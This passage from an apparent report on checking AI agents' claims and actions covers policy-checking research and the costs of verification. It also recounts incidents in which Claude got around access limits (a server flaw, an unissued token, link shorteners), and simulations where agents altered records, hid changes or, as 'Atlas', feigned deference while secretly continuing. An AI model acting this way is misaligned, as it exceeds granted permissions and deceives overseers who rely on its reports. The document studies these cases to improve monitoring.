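| Ran commands on a university's server while trying to reach a scientific tool | The server's software had a real flaw | A limit on what the agent may do to outside servers |
| Queried a state agency's database without paying the fee | An access token from the agency's public dashboard was valid | A rule against using credentials that nobody gave the agent |
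| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages | The short links led to the intended pages | Applying the limits to each link's final destination |

A truth filter would have found no false claims to reject, because Claude was right about the flaw and the token, which is why the workarounds succeeded. Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

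Anthropic found most of these cases by reviewing transcripts, although Evans and colleagues had expected actions to be hard to read. The main difficulty is knowing which actions are allowed. A command that uses an access token can look the same whether or not the agent has permission to use it.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company didn't disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so we can't tell from the report what share of unwanted actions a truth filter would catch. The false tip is the only case described in which a false statement was clearly the problem. Anthropic has since built software that blocked every described case in the company's tests. That is encouraging, but workarounds nobody has seen yet would be harder to block.

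### Which rules a program can check

Written rules make permission easier to check, but someone has to decide how to check each rule. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A simple program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If a developer gives that question to a simple program, it might approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict without alerting anyone to the mistake.

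*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) uses this example and tests whether language models can tell the two kinds of condition apart. Rhodes collected 832 separate conditions from six sources, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA, and the rules of a working AI agent that handles credit. Four older models labelled each condition as one that a fixed procedure could settle or one that needed judgement. Rhodes repeated the test with different instructions and wordings, which produced about 22,000 labels.

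The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappa scores between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the 231 conditions from regulatory texts, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as checkable by a program, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way.

Of the credit agent's 73 conditions, 24 needed judgement, and the models tended to misclassify these as conditions a program could settle. GPT-4o did so for 71% of them, and even Claude Opus, the most cautious of the four models, did so for 29%. A newer reasoning model did so for 92%. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, but the error is dangerous because it sends questions of judgement to programs that can't settle them.

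Requiring all four models to agree helped much less on the credit agent's rules than on regulations. When all four said that a program could check a condition, they were right 97% of the time on regulations but 83% of the time (34 of 41 conditions) on the agent's rules.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulations. The models reached a unanimous answer on 71 conditions that had previously divided them, but only 57.7% of those answers were right. Labelling all 71 as checkable by a program would have been right 74.6% of the time.

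Small errors also build up, because a rule may contain several conditions. If a model sorts each condition correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would sort a five-part rule correctly only about 59% of the time.

Rhodes proposes testing the checking program instead of trusting the models' opinion of it. The program must use information that the agent can't write, its result must change when that information changes, and rewording the record must not change the result. For example, the credit agent must not record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program can easily read the record's consent field, but the agent fills in that field, so the program would be checking only what the agent wrote. A note by Maria's agent that "the user approved this purchase" also proves little, while a confirmation sent from Maria's own phone is much better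 evidence.

This test rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly called checkable. But it replaced only 27% of the calls to a language-model judge, compared with 56% when Rhodes relied on the models' agreement alone. About 85% of the conditions it accepted were checkable, only slightly more than with agreement alone.

The evidence is limited because the credit rules came from a single agent, Rhodes tested the programs on 36 invented records, and a language model supplied the reference labels for the regulations. Agreement was also low, between 0.34 and 0.48, on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted, so the language model's labels alone don't explain the disagreement.

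### Checking the agent's report

When Maria's agent reports that it booked the flight and paid £100, a checker can compare the report with the airline's and the bank's records. This is one of the best uses of fact-checking for agents, because the claims are specific and someone else holds the evidence. Comparing the report with the agent's own log is a much weaker check. If the agent logged a booking that never happened, the report would match the log and pass a groundedness check.

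Agents in simulations have created misleading records. Anthropic's case studies include one agent that altered records, another that hid a code change, and a third that mislabelled a transcript. In cases like these, a checker needs an original copy that the agent can't edit.

An agent can also misrepresent what it is going to do. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude played an assistant called Atlas at an AI company. Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation and raised them with the fictional chief executive, who decided to release the model anyway. Atlas replied, "I respect that the call is yours to make", but continued working in secret. A fact-checker could not have refuted that reply when Atlas sent it, so a monitor would have had to keep a record of it and compare it with what Atlas did next.

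These simulations show that agents can give misleading accounts of their work, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of its actions. A developer could estimate how often agents falsely report finishing work by mixing impossible tasks in with ordinary ones and counting how many of the impossible ones the agents report as done.

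An agent's report can be accurate and still mislead, as when "I booked your flight for £100" leaves out the five o'clock departure. The agent also reports after it has paid, so checking the report can't prevent the purchase. It can only help Maria cancel in time or avoid using the same website again.

### Holding an action until the check is finished

A check can prevent a bad purchase only if it finishes before the agent pays. Checking everything the agent reads would be too slow. Suppose Maria's agent reads 1,000 claims while comparing flights. At SkillCheck's 51 seconds and seven US cents per claim, checking them one at a time would take about 14 hours and cost $70. Checking only six claims that matter to the purchase would take about five minutes and cost 42 cents.

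Checking written rules can be much faster. Rhodes estimates that a simple program takes microseconds, while a language-model judge takes seconds. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into programs, each of which returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The programs run while the agent is working, so they add little delay unless they find a violation. The system then discards what the agent wrote after the point where it went wrong, explains the problem and lets the agent try again. After too many failed corrections, it returns no solution.

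Actions that change something, such as writing to a database, have to wait until the check finishes. The checks restrict the agent, but in a test based on telecom customer service they also made it more useful. Qwen3-30B, a small model, completed 87% of tasks with the system and 32% without it.

The programs work best with precise rules. A rule that refunds must go to the original payment method is easy to turn into a program, but "prioritize customer satisfaction" is not. A language model may also have to extract the facts that the programs check, and an extraction error can make the result wrong.

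Bhat and colleagues define an agent's work so far as compliant with the policy as long as no rule returns "false", so an "unknown" is not a violation. That makes sense while Maria's agent is still comparing flights, because the missing information may turn up later. Just before an irreversible payment, though, a developer may want to treat "unknown" as a reason to stop.

Whether a fact-check is worth the wait depends on what it could save. A simple rule is to check when

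p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × M

where p is the chance that the seller is lying, c is the share of lies the check catches, and L is the loss from paying a dishonest seller. On the other side, k is the cost of the check, f is the share of honest offers it wrongly blocks, and M is the loss from missing an honest offer.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that Maria's £100 ticket is fake and the check would catch 65% of fakes. The check would save her an average of 0.02 × 0.65 × £100 = £1.30. If it costs 30p and wrongly blocks 10% of honest offers, costing Maria £5 each time, its average cost is about 79p, so it is worth doing. But if the bank would return £80 of any money lost to fraud, the average saving falls to 26p and the check costs more than it saves. The same checker can therefore be worth using for a bank transfer that nobody can reverse but not for a protected card payment.

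Waiting is also risky, because the fare may rise while the checker searches, and a donation after an earthquake may arrive too late to help. An agent could reserve the ticket without paying, or donate to a charity Maria already trusts, which would limit the damage even if some claims remain unverified.

Some actions can't be undone even when someone notices the mistake quickly. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model published a software package while believing it was in a simulation. The package was online for only about an hour, but it ran on 15 real systems.
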